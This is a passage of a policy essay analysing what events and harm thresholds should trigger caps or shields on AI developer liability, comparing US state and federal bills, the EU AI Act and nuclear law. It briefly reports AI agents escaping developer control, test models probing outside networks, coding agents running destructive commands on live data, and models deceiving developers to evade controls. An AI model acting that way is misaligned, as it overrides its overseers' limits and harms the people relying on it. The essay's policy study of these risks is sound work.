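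Drafters disagree about which threats belong on the list. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has shown members of Congress a draft bill that would let the government block a model over certain risks. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays an October 2026 report by Politico. A nerve gas attack on a subway would therefore fit California's list but not Anthropic's, unless the model had also escaped control. Senator Ted Cruz has described talks on a separate Senate bill as concerning biological or nuclear threats (Stan, 2026, *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*). The negotiators had published no text by mid-September.

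California's law covers a cyberattack only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight. A criminal who directs a model step by step through a break-in at a bank is supervising it, and the law's provision on CBRN weapons doesn't apply to a computer break-in. The attack therefore falls outside the law's list of events, however much it costs. Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill, would partly close this gap by covering assistance with a "cyber weapon".

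The word "weapon" leaves out accidents. A student who follows a model's advice and unintentionally creates a dangerous virus has arguably not made a biological weapon, even though the virus makes people just as ill as one made deliberately. An AI-assisted fraud that empties thousands of pension accounts, or trading software that crashes a market, also involves no weapon on any of these lists. A legislature can add threats as they appear, but usually too late to help the victims of the first attack of a new kind.

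### A technical failure

A trigger could instead depend on something going wrong with the model. The two failures that appear most often in legislation are loss of control and theft of the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

Theft is easier to establish than loss of control, because copying a large file from a company's servers may leave records of who logged in and how much data left the network. SB 53 does not define loss of control, and whether a model has escaped control depends on what its developer or user had allowed it to do. If a hospital gives an agent permission to delete old files and the agent deletes the records of current patients, the hospital may call this a loss of control. The developer can reply that the agent stayed within its permissions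 and made a mistake.

This lets companies influence whether an event qualifies. If a company grants an agent very broad permissions, fewer of the agent's actions could count as an escape. A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot have them stolen, so later misuse of that model would never meet a test based on theft. Most harm by criminals who use an ordinary commercial account would not qualify either, because nothing failed.

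California's law requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which include loss of control of a model and theft of or other unauthorized access to its weights, but only if they cause death or bodily injury. An analysis for the California Legislature explains that amendments limited some categories of incident to those that result in harm. The federal FRONTIER Act omits that condition for both failures, so an escape that injured nobody would count as a loss of control under the bill but not under California's law. This difference matters in practice because AI agents have already caused security incidents after escaping their developers' control, as CNA reported in October.

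The federal approach suits a reporting law, since regulators want to hear about an escape before anyone dies. But a liability cap matters only once there are losses to limit. If a thief copies a model in March and another criminal uses the copy to attack a hospital in November, the victims have no losses to claim until the attack. The law would have to specify whether the incident is the theft, the attack or both.

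### Conduct that would be a crime

Many harmful acts by AI agents would be crimes if people committed them. A test based on this comparison covers methods no one has invented yet, because it depends on the act, such as stealing money, rather than on how the agent does it.

Investigators can often reconstruct the agent's actions from its logs, but criminal law also depends on a person's state of mind. Murder generally requires an intent to kill or something close to it, and theft requires an intent to take what belongs to someone else. To apply the test, a court must either decide what a model intended or guess what a person in its place would have been thinking.

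An AI agent that controls the dose of chemicals at a waterworks might misread a sensor and poison a town. A person who made this mistake would not be guilty of murder, and probably not of assault, so the event would fall outside SB 53 unless the agent had evaded control. If the trigger included crimes of negligence, the poisoning might qualify, depending on how careless the hypothetical person had been and whether state law makes that kind of carelessness a crime. Criminal codes differ, so the same event could qualify in one state but not in another.

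Companies could also manipulate the requirement that no human meaningfully intervene. A company could employ someone to approve thousands of an agent's actions each hour, with no time to read them. SB 53 does not define "meaningful", so a court might count these approvals as meaningful oversight, which would take the event out of the definition, or it might not.

Insurers would also have reason to object. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists randomness among the classic conditions for insuring a loss. If a company can add or remove a nominal supervisor to affect whether a loss falls under the insured regime, that condition is less fully met.

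### Damage to critical infrastructure

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) includes the failure of critical infrastructure among the AI catastrophes that might force a government rescue. AI agents could cause such a failure on a criminal's orders or because law-abiding users lost control of them. A trigger based on what was damaged would cover both cases without requiring a court to decide which one occurred.

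Utilities and hospitals also know quickly when their systems stop working, and they record how long an outage lasts and whom it affects. They may take much longer to learn that an AI model caused the failure. Power stations fail for many reasons, so the test would still require proof of a connection to AI.

The main difficulty is deciding which infrastructure is "critical". Since 2001, federal law has defined the term broadly, as physical or virtual systems so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy, or public health or safety. A national payment network clearly qualifies, but a single rural clinic may not, even though losing it could be fatal for its patients. Which systems are vital also changes over time. If hospitals and banks come to depend on one AI service, that service may itself become critical infrastructure, and an outage could then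 qualify even if it involved no attack by the model.

An object-based test would omit frauds against individuals and a pandemic that leaves equipment intact. It would help most as one of several alternative tests in a trigger.

### Training compute

The closest counterpart to nuclear law's list of materials is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's chips perform to train a model. A common estimate for a standard model is:

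operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with one trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) on 20 trillion tokens (pieces of words) takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, slightly above the threshold of 10²⁶ in California's SB 53. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for the models it considers most likely to pose systemic risks at 10²⁵, as PPC Land notes. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is above the European threshold but below California's.

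A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, and an auditor can check the estimate against records of chip use. A compute threshold can therefore restrict which models a regime covers, but the law needs another test for what a model must do to trigger the cap. Without one, a frontier model that gave someone bad tax advice would qualify.

The relationship between compute and danger changes quickly, because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from fewer operations. California's legislature acknowledged this in SB 53, finding that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future. The uranium in a fuel rod, by contrast, will be as hazardous in thirty years as it is now, allowing for radioactive decay.

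Developers also have ways to stay below a threshold. SB 53 adds the compute used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications to that of the original training, so a developer cannot stay below its threshold by splitting one large training run into several small ones. The law does not mention distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one. The small model can acquire some of the large model's abilities with far less training compute. The threshold also excludes the compute a model uses after training, when it works on a problem.

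Trout proposes "effective compute", which multiplies the number of training operations by a factor for the efficiency of the training method. If new methods are three times as efficient as the reference method, a model trained with 4 × 10²⁵ operations has an effective compute of 1.2 × 10²⁶ and exceeds a threshold of 10²⁶. A government agency would estimate the factor. This would keep the threshold more current, but the agency's estimate would be easier to dispute than a count of operations. Efficiency may also vary by task, since a method that greatly improves a model's mathematics may do little for its knowledge of viruses.

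Trout criticizes the fees nuclear operators once paid for government indemnity because they were based on a plant's maximum power output, so operators could not lower them by improving safety. A compute threshold has the same limitation, since a developer can get below it by training a smaller model but not by training a safer one. Trout's program would also factor expert risk estimates into the fees.

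Legislators differ on how to update their thresholds. California's Department of Technology must review the definition of a frontier model every year, starting by January 2027, and recommend changes to the legislature. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The FRONTIER Act would let a federal official raise the threshold by regulation, but not lower it. The official would have to consider advances in efficiency, even though these are a reason to lower the threshold. Only Congress could extend the Act to smaller models if they became dangerous.

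### How fusion fell outside the list of materials

Nuclear law's list of materials has been hard to apply to a new technology, fusion. Conventional reactors split uranium or plutonium atoms. Fusion machines, which companies are trying to develop into power stations, instead join light atoms, usually two forms of hydrogen called deuterium and tritium. Neither is source material or special nuclear material, two of the three classes in the American definition of a nuclear incident.

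The third class, byproduct material, originally depended on where the radioactivity came from. Tritium from a conventional reactor qualified because the reactor used special nuclear material, but tritium from a fusion machine did not clearly qualify, even though it would be just as dangerous to a neighbor. In 2005 Congress added some material that particle accelerators make radioactive, but it was still arguable whether the class covered material from fusion.

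The Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided in 2023 to regulate fusion machines under its rules for byproduct material rather than those for reactors. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 supported that decision by adding fusion machines to the language on accelerators. This settled much of the licensing question but left some questions about compensation open. The compulsory insurance and shared premiums of the Price-Anderson Act apply to licensed reactors. A fusion accident might therefore count as a nuclear incident, which would restrict lawsuits, without the money that the reactor scheme provides. The Vienna Convention leaves a similar doubt about fusion because it defines a nuclear reactor by a chain reaction of fission, the splitting of atoms.

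An AI law that lists models by training compute could fail in the same way. If many small models, each far below the threshold, worked together and became as capable as one frontier model, their victims would have to argue over whether the group counts as a single model. A neighbor of a fusion plant would similarly have to argue over the origin of a gas.

### How Illinois SB3444 combines the tests

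The most relevant bill for liability, Illinois SB3444, uses three of these substitutes together. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* concerns "critical harm", which means mass casualties or very large property damage that a frontier model caused or "materially enabled". The harm must come about in one of two ways:

- through the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
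- through conduct with no meaningful human intervention that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or negligence if a person did it, or would amount to soliciting or aiding such a crime

The Illinois bill's provision on crimes is broader than California's because it covers any offense with one of those mental states, so the careless poisoning at the waterworks might qualify. Offenses that require no mental state, such as some pollution violations, do not count. The bill does not mention cyberattacks separately, so neither provision covers an attack that a human directs.

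A model qualifies as a frontier model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations or cost more than $100 million in compute. The cost test can cover a model below the operations threshold, but the same training run costs less as chips become cheaper. A company that owns its chips may also calculate a lower cost than one that rents them.

SB3444 would create a liability shield, not a cap, and it would protect only developers. To qualify, a developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, so negligence alone would not disqualify it. It must also have published a safety protocol, followed it before releasing the model, and published a transparency report at release. As worded, the shield requires the developer to follow the protocol only before release, even though the protocol must explain how the developer will monitor a model it deploys.

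The bill's publication requirements do not apply if the developer does not reasonably foresee a material difference between the new model and one it has already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol also counts as compliant if it agrees to follow the safety requirements under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, or signs an agreement that gives a federal agency access to its models for evaluation. Complying with a similar framework in another state also suffices. The exemption for European or federal commitments treats the developer as having complied with the entire subsection, which includes the bar on reckless conduct. A court would probably limit this exemption to the paperwork requirements, but a developer accused of recklessness could argue that it covers reckless conduct too.

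Under Trout's proposal, a victim may want an event to qualify because she would then have access to insurance and would not need to prove fault. Under SB3444, the Illinois liability shield, a victim instead wants the event to fall outside the definition. Her lawyers would argue that a human meaningfully intervened, and the developer would argue that its model acted alone. A drafter who copied the Illinois wording into a capped regime would be using language written to decide when victims lose their claims.

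OpenAI supported the bill. According to PPC Land, Caitlin Niedermeyer of its Global Affairs team testified that inconsistent state rules could create friction without improving safety much. Another company representative said the approach focused on reducing serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed the bill. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argued that developers need the threat of liability as a reason to worry about these risks. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI project cited his group's polling, in which 90 percent of people in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. Because an advocacy group asked the question, and asked it about an exemption, the result may not predict opinion about a cap with compulsory insurance.

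Weil also objected to copying nuclear law. He argued that scientists broadly know what rules prevent nuclear disasters but have no such consensus about AI. If the government covered the largest AI losses without comparable regulation, he said, it would in effect be giving up on reducing them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI suggested compulsory insurance as an intermediate step, because insurers would then have to work out how large the risks are.

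Senator Bill Cunningham, the bill's sponsor, filed it in February and wrote in April that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief. The Illinois General Assembly recorded four successive committee deadlines for the bill after it was filed. On the last of them, May 22, 2026, the Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments committee.

### Events that trigger reports and regulatory powers

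The AI laws that have passed use similar descriptions of events for other purposes. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, repeats California's three kinds of event almost word for word. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. It expressly preserves existing rights and remedies and gives victims no new right to sue. Enforcement starts in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as substantially modeled on the California and New York laws.

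The EU AI Act instead defines a "serious incident" by its outcome. An incident or malfunction of an AI system qualifies if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the harmful outcomes in the table, even if it involves no weapon, crime or escape.

| Law or draft | Events covered | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Help with CBRN weapons; autonomous cyberattack or listed crimes; evasion of control | Safety plans and incident reports |
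| Illinois SB 315 | Modeled on California and New York | Safety plans and incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act (House bill) | California's events, plus help with cyber weapons | Federal oversight of developers |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | Biological weapon; cyberattack; evasion of developer's controls | A judge may suspend a model |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Incident reports |
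| Illinois SB3444 (bill) | CBRN weapon; autonomous conduct that would be a crime | Shield from liability, if conditions are met |

The European definition is the only one in the table that would cover a mistake by a model that stayed under control and did nothing resembling a crime. A single death is enough to meet it. That threshold is reasonable for requiring a report, but using it to trigger a liability cap would extend the cap to a very large number of ordinary accidents. The infrastructure provision is surprisingly narrow because the disruption must be irreversible, and a two-week blackout, though serious, may not qualify once the power returns.

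A reporting law can use a broad or vague definition because a mistaken report only creates some paperwork for the developer. In a capped regime, the same mistake could reduce victims' total compensation by billions of dollars. The stakes in Anthropic's draft are also higher than those of a report, since a suspension could halt a company's main product. According to CNA, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to order a suspension, and the risk would have to be imminent as well as foreseeable. That test covers harm that a court can still prevent, while a liability trigger applies to harm that has already happened.

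The American definition of catastrophic risk has the same problem. SB 53 covers events that have already happened by defining one type of critical safety incident as harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk". Because the risk must be foreseeable, a disaster that no one could have foreseen may not qualify. In a capped regime with strict liability, its victims would have to rely on ordinary negligence law, which also usually requires proof that the harm was foreseeable. A drafter who borrows this definition for a compensation scheme would need to remove the word "foreseeable".

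## How much harm the event must cause

American AI laws and bills usually require both a particular kind of event and a minimum amount of harm, typically 50 or 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion of damage. Legislators wrote these figures mainly for safety plans and incident reports, and in one bill for a complete liability shield. If a drafter copied them into a law that caps liability, the victims of a large disaster could receive less money in total than the victims of a slightly smaller one.

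### The thresholds in American laws and bills

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats the threshold in California's SB 53. Illinois SB 315 takes effect in January 2027, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls its definition "virtually identical" to those two. Anthropic's draft federal bill uses the same numbers, according to a Politico report quoted in Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). The table uses Politico's wording for that draft.

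| Law or bill | People | Money | Legal purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Mass casualties, with no number | At least $500 million of damage | Safety duties and limits on releasing a model |
| Illinois SB3444 (bill) | "the death or serious injury of 100 or more people" | "at least $1,000,000,000 of damages to rights in property" | Shield from liability, if conditions are met |
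| California SB 53 | "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" | More than $1 billion "in damage to, or loss of, property" | Safety plans and incident reports |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Safety plans and incident reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Safety plans and incident reports |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | "killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people" | "more than $1 billion in damages" | A judge may suspend a model |

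In the bills that set thresholds for both casualties and property damage, an event must meet at least one of them in full. A disaster that kills 40 people and destroys $900 million of property meets neither. Deaths and serious injuries count together, but neither SB 53 nor SB3444 defines a serious injury. Lawyers could therefore argue over whether a fifty-first victim's broken wrist is serious enough for the event to meet the threshold.

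The money tests leave out some losses. SB 53 counts tangible and intangible property, so an emptied bank account probably qualifies, but wages lost during a blackout probably do not. California and New York also exclude falls in the value of equity, such as company shares. Without that exclusion, a one-day drop in a very large company's share price might satisfy the test.

Most of these laws and drafts set thresholds for risk, before any harm has occurred. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) notes that the thresholds in Anthropic's draft concern anticipated harm. A regulator can act on a forecast that a model might kill more than 50 people, but a court needs to know the actual death toll before it can apply a cap.

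SB 1047 had a separate test for fines. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a developer could owe up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train its model, and up to 30 percent for a repeat offense. Bodily harm to one person could be enough for a fine. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, he objected to its focus on the largest models and its disregard for how people use them, but he did not mention the amount of harm.

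### Where the numbers came from

The casualty figure used to be higher. In SB 53 it was more than 100 people, according to an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also used 100, according to the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to the RAISE Act* (2025), and another bill from the Illinois General Assembly used more than 100. All three bills already had the $1 billion figure.

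By September 2025, California had halved the number of casualties in its definition. Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing New York's bill with text taken almost word for word from California's, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* cites Politico as saying that Anthropic's draft also mirrors language in California laws, including SB 53. Because the other drafters seem to have copied California, the agreement among three states and a leading developer is weak evidence that 50 people and $1 billion are the right figures.

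Nobody appears to have published a reason for either number. The California committee does explain the choice of events, saying it wanted to cover harms that frontier models make easier to cause than earlier tools such as search engines did. It also lists concessions to the bill's opponents, but a concession would not explain halving the casualty figure, because that made the bill broader. The committee's synopsis describes the threshold as "more than 50 deaths", although the bill also counts serious injuries.

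In its June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) defines catastrophic risk by "significant death, injury, or damage" but gives no figure in the main text. A footnote recommends a definition in line with SB 53.

Mother Jones objects that under Anthropic's draft, the government could not block a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people. This objection supports a lower threshold in a law that gives the government power over a model. Lowering the threshold for a liability cap would instead leave victims worse off, because the cap would apply to more of their claims.

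### When a larger disaster pays less

Let L be the total of all valid losses, T the threshold and C the cap, all in dollars. The most that victims can recover together is:

- L, if L is less than T
- the smaller of L and C, if L is T or more

Suppose the threshold is $1 billion and the cap is $500 million, which is also the amount of private insurance at a nuclear site. If a disaster does $990 million of damage, the victims can recover all of it, but if it does $1 billion, they can recover only half. A family that lost a $200,000 house would be entitled to $200,000 after the smaller disaster and $100,000 after the larger one.

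| Total losses | Recoverable with a cap of $2 billion | Recoverable with a cap of $500 million | Recoverable under a shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 million | $400 million | $400 million | $400 million |
| $990 million | $990 million | $990 million | $990 million |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | $500 million | $0 |
| $4 billion | $2 billion | $500 million | $0 |

The drop disappears if the cap, C, is at least the threshold, T. Victims can recover almost T when the damage is just below the threshold, so a cap of T or more leaves them no worse off when the damage crosses it. With the $2 billion cap, recovery rises with the damage up to $2 billion and then stays there.

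If C is at least T, total recovery is the smaller of L and C for every possible disaster, so the threshold doesn't affect how much money victims can recover in total. It can still matter for the regime's other features, such as strict liability, compulsory insurance and the rule that victims may sue only the developer. But a legislature that wants only a cap doesn't need a harm threshold, and setting one above the cap makes total recovery drop at the threshold for no good reason.

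The drop would also distort lawsuits. Suppose victims have proved $990 million of losses, and another company claims $10 million. If its claim succeeds, the developer's total bill falls from $990 million to $500 million, and the other victims together lose $495 million. The developer would therefore have reason to welcome the claim and the other victims to fight it. A court also could not safely order full payment to early claimants while the total might still reach $1 billion.

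The amount victims collect may not drop when the amount they are owed does. If a developer has $300 million and no insurance, the victims of the $990 million disaster collect only $300 million. If the regime for larger disasters requires $500 million of insurance, the victims of the $1 billion disaster collect more. The drop in what victims are owed mainly harms them when the developer could have paid.

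Trout's proposal would avoid the problem if the cap were anywhere near the $200 billion he mentions, which is 200 times the threshold in SB 53. But legislators might lower the cap to keep premiums affordable without also lowering a threshold copied from SB 53.

### The hundredth casualty

Under the Illinois bill SB3444, crossing the threshold can end claims. Suppose a developer's carelessness leads to an event of a kind the bill covers, and 99 people are seriously injured. They can sue for negligence. If one more person is seriously injured, the event becomes a "critical harm", and all 100 lose their claims against the developer if it was not reckless and met the bill's other conditions.

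The bill's wording may also treat victims of the same event differently. The Illinois General Assembly text defines critical harm as either the casualties or the property damage, and the shield covers liability for "critical harms". Suppose 100 people are hurt and a factory owner loses $20 million of equipment, far below the $1 billion threshold for property damage. Under a literal reading, the factory owner could still sue but the injured people could not. A court might instead treat all losses from the event alike, but the bill does not address the question.

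### Comparing casualties with dollars

The condition that C be at least T works only when both are sums of money. Tort law sets no fixed sum for harm to fifty people, because an injured person's damages depend on age, earnings and medical needs. A young adult who needs lifelong care may have a larger claim than the family of someone who died.

Suppose 51 people suffer serious injuries and nobody loses any property. If the average claim is $2 million, the total is $102 million, well under a $500 million cap. If the average is $10 million, the total is $510 million and the cap reduces every claim slightly. Whether the harm at the threshold exceeds the cap depends on the average claim, which nobody knows until the claims are in.

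If either of two tests can trigger the cap, the cap must be higher to avoid a drop in the total victims can recover. Under SB 53's figures, the worst event that meets neither test seriously injures exactly 50 people and does exactly $1 billion of property damage. If the average injury claim is $10 million, the losses total $1.5 billion, and victims could recover all of it in a regime with these thresholds. One more injury would trigger the cap, so the cap would have to be at least $1.5 billion to avoid a drop, even though the only dollar figure in the threshold is $1 billion.

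Losses that count toward neither test raise the figure. If the same event also cost workers $3 billion in wages that the law lets them recover, the total just below the threshold would be $4.5 billion. Minor injuries have the same effect because only serious ones count. Since these losses have no upper limit, any fixed cap could still let liability drop at the threshold. A drafter can solve this by counting the same losses toward the threshold that the cap covers and adding them into one dollar total.

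That solution can be slow, because a court may need years to value the claims of the dead and the hospitalized, while officials can count them within weeks. It might therefore be better to use a casualty count to decide quickly whether a fund should make emergency payments, and the dollar total to decide later whether the cap applies.

### Other uses for the size of the harm

American nuclear law applies its cap to any nuclear incident, however small. This creates no drop in liability, because an accident that costs one neighbor $50,000 is far below the limit. AI law would find it harder to do without a harm threshold if it also made the developer strictly and exclusively liable. Every piece of bad advice from a chatbot might then become a case against the developer, and victims would lose the right to sue a hospital or bank that used the chatbot carelessly. A regime without a harm threshold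 would need to define narrowly the kinds of event it covers.

A threshold can also help victims, as the extraordinary nuclear occurrence (ENO) does by removing legal defenses after a severe accident. An AI law could apply its cap to every qualifying event and impose strict liability only above a certain amount of harm. Victims just below the line could still complain that they had to prove negligence because 50 people were injured instead of 51. But a worse disaster would never reduce the total that the law allows victims to recover.

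A third design uses the threshold to decide when a fund starts paying. The developer pays the losses up to a fixed sum, A, and the fund pays losses above A, up to its own limit, F:

payment from the fund = the smaller of (L − A) and F, when L is more than A

If A is $1 billion and F is $10 billion, the developer pays the full cost of a $990 million disaster. If the disaster costs $1.2 billion, the developer pays $1 billion and the fund pays $200 million. Each extra dollar of damage adds a dollar of recovery until the fund runs out. The retrospective premiums that American reactor owners pay after a nuclear accident work the same way, covering damage beyond the site's own insurance. Trout's proposed government program for uninsurable AI risks could take the same form.

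This design depends on someone paying the first $1 billion. If the developer has only $300 million and the disaster costs $900 million, the fund pays nothing and $600 million of the victims' losses go uncompensated. The law would have to require insurance up to A, or let the fund start paying at a lower amount for developers with less money.

Inflation will also erode the value of any of these sums. At 3 percent a year, $1 billion loses half its purchasing power in about 24 years, so an unadjusted threshold would apply the cap to smaller and smaller disasters. The casualty threshold needs no adjustment, so the additional events would qualify through property damage.

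A legislature that adjusts either the threshold or the cap for inflation should adjust both. Suppose the threshold starts at $1 billion and the cap at $1.2 billion, and only the threshold rises by 3 percent a year. The threshold overtakes the cap in the seventh year, creating the drop in liability even though the legislature never voted for it. The ENO's fixed dollar thresholds cause no such drop in nuclear law because the ENO doesn't trigger the cap.

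Drafters of AI rules have paid more attention to keeping other figures current than to updating the harm threshold. Anthropic's framework adjusts its $500 million revenue test for inflation, but the California definition it recommends sets a fixed $1 billion threshold for harm. In the text that AGORA reproduces, California's yearly review of SB 53's definitions does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk. New York's law provides more opportunity for revision, because the office that runs the RAISE Act must include any recommended updates to the law in its annual reports from 2028.

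### Near misses

Trout's definition of a Critical AI Occurrence includes events that "easily could have caused" catastrophic losses. In a pure near miss, nobody is harmed, so nobody has a claim and the cap has nothing to limit. The phrase matters when an event causes some loss but far less than it might have.

With a threshold of $1 billion and a cap of $500 million, a disaster that did $990 million of damage would qualify for the cap under Trout's wording, because it could almost certainly have done another $10 million. This removes the sudden drop in victims' total recovery at $1 billion, but only by extending the cap to the victims of somewhat smaller disasters. Their total recovery stays the same if the cap is at least as high as the threshold.

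The parties would then argue about what "easily" means instead of how large the damage was. An agent that breaks into a power company's network and stops by itself might have had one chance in ten of blacking out a region, or one in a thousand. Trout gives no minimum probability. A victim with a small loss would argue for the higher probability because strict liability would help her, and the developer would usually argue for the lower one.

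The choice of threshold matters in practice because recent incidents have caused far less harm than the proposed thresholds require. Business Today lists test models that escaped from closed environments to probe outside networks and coding agents that ran destructive commands on live data, and notes that none caused catastrophic casualties or billions of dollars in destruction. A trigger that required $1 billion of actual damage would have covered none of these incidents, while one that included near misses might have covered some, depending on what experts thought could have happened next.

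Reporting laws already cover some events that harm nobody. Under SB 53, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Anthropic's framework would also require a report when someone steals a model's weights, even if no one is hurt. These reports warn regulators, and an insurer could use them to raise a developer's premium or inspect its security, even if the event doesn't trigger a liability cap.

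A near-miss trigger could help victims mainly by covering the cost of precautions. Suppose an AI agent gains access to the controls of a regional power grid. The agent does no damage, but the operator disconnects part of the network for a day and spends $40 million on emergency work. Ordinary negligence law often denies claims for purely financial loss, so calling the event a Critical AI Occurrence would not by itself entitle the operator to recover the $40 million. The statute would have to expressly cover the cost of reasonable precautions, as the nuclear treaties do and as American law does more narrowly for an official evacuation.

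The definition would have to specify whether the cost of precautions counts toward the harm threshold. If 10,000 companies each spend $100,000 to take their systems offline after a warning about a rogue agent, the total is $1 billion. Counting that money could trigger the cap even if the warning was false and nobody was injured. SB 53's phrase "damage to, or loss of, property" would probably exclude these costs, but the broader word "damages" in Politico's account of Anthropic's draft might not.

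## Harm done by people who misuse a model

A biological attack planned with an AI model involves a criminal as well as the model. In ordinary tort law, a manufacturer is often not liable when a criminal uses its product to hurt someone. Nuclear law generally holds the plant operator liable for sabotage and terrorism, but not for war. The drafter of an AI trigger has to choose between these approaches, then decide how large a part the model must have played in the crime.

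### When a crime relieves the manufacturer

A careless defendant is liable only if its carelessness was the "proximate cause" of the loss, meaning that the connection between them is close enough for a court to recognize. Another person's crime can break that connection, and lawyers then call the crime a superseding or supervening cause.

*Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives USA* (1996) arose from the bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City. Victims sued ICI, which they believed had made the ammonium nitrate fertilizer in the bomb. Under Oklahoma law, a later crime relieves the manufacturer if it was:

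- independent of what the manufacturer did
- enough by itself to bring about the harm
- not reasonably foreseeable

The federal district court dismissed the case before trial. The victims had alleged that ICI employees attended a symposium in the early 1970s where a speaker warned that someone could drive a 20-ton truckload of the fertilizer into a town. The judge accepted that ICI could have foreseen a bomb somewhere in the United States, but he held that that was not enough. The typical buyer was a farmer, and one of the bombers had allegedly bought the fertilizer under a false name from a farm cooperative in Kansas. The judge held that making a crime easier is different from causing it, even if the crime could not have happened without the product.

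The owner of the World Trade Center brought a similar case against fertilizer manufacturers over the 1993 bombing there, and also lost. According to Riker Danzig's *PA of New York and New Jersey v. Arcadian Corp.*, the owner alleged that the manufacturers knew or should have known that terrorists had already used such fertilizers in bombs, and that they failed to make the fertilizers impossible to detonate.

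Boeing was less successful when families of victims of the September 11, 2001 attacks sued it, arguing that weak cockpit doors had let the hijackers take over two of its aircraft. In *In Re September 11 Litigation* (2003), the federal district court in Manhattan refused to dismiss their negligence claims. A crime does not break the chain of causation if it was reasonably foreseeable, and under Virginia law liability required only that Boeing could have foreseen that some injury would probably result, not the exact attack. The judge distinguished the fertilizer cases because an intruder in the cockpit was the danger that a secure door should prevent. He was ruling on the families' allegations, before either side had gathered evidence, so the decision did not establish that Boeing was liable.

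Foreseeability still has limits. Insurance Journal (2012) reported a later ruling that United Airlines owed no duty to the leaseholder of 7 World Trade Center. The hijackers had boarded another airline's plane and crashed it into a different tower, whose collapse brought down the leaseholder's building.

A frontier model has many lawful uses, like the fertilizer, but it also resembles the cockpit door because its developer tries to prevent misuse. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests and may monitor accounts for dangerous activity. A developer that publishes tests of whether its model can help someone make biological weapons can hardly claim that such misuse was unforeseeable. It could still argue, as ICI did, that the attacker acted independently.

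American courts are now considering this kind of argument. The family of a man killed in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT discussed how lethal the suspect's weapons were and when the student union was busiest (CNA, *Family of Florida mass shooting victim sues OpenAI in US court*, 2026). OpenAI replies that the chatbot gave factual answers available from many public sources. In a woman's suit over the same shooting, the company also argues that it could not have known what the shooter planned (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In November it asked the court to dismiss amended versions of the Florida claims (Mathur-Ashton, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, 2026).

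Another 41 suits concern a February 2026 attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which the shooter killed eight people. OpenAI had closed the shooter's account eight months earlier without telling the police. According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas* (2026), the plaintiffs say that two employees thought the threat was credible and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI says the conversations did not meet its threshold for doing so, and that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. It also argues that the First Amendment protects chatbot conversations and that ChatGPT is a service, which would rule out liability for a defective product. On December 3 the judge ordered most of the conversations made public but did not address who caused the deaths, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones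 de ChatGPT* (2026).

Neither shooting would count as a "critical harm" under SB3444, the Illinois liability shield bill, because a person fired the guns and no chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon was involved. The cases may show how much protection victims of misuse would have if a regime that capped AI liability left them out.

### Sabotage, terrorism and war in nuclear law

The U.S. Code's *§ 2014. Definitions* defines a nuclear incident as "any occurrence" that does harm through nuclear material, which covers sabotage as well as equipment failure. The section separately excludes "claims arising out of an act of war" from public liability. An enemy missile that hit a reactor would therefore cause a nuclear incident, but its victims could not claim under the scheme. The section does not define "act of war".

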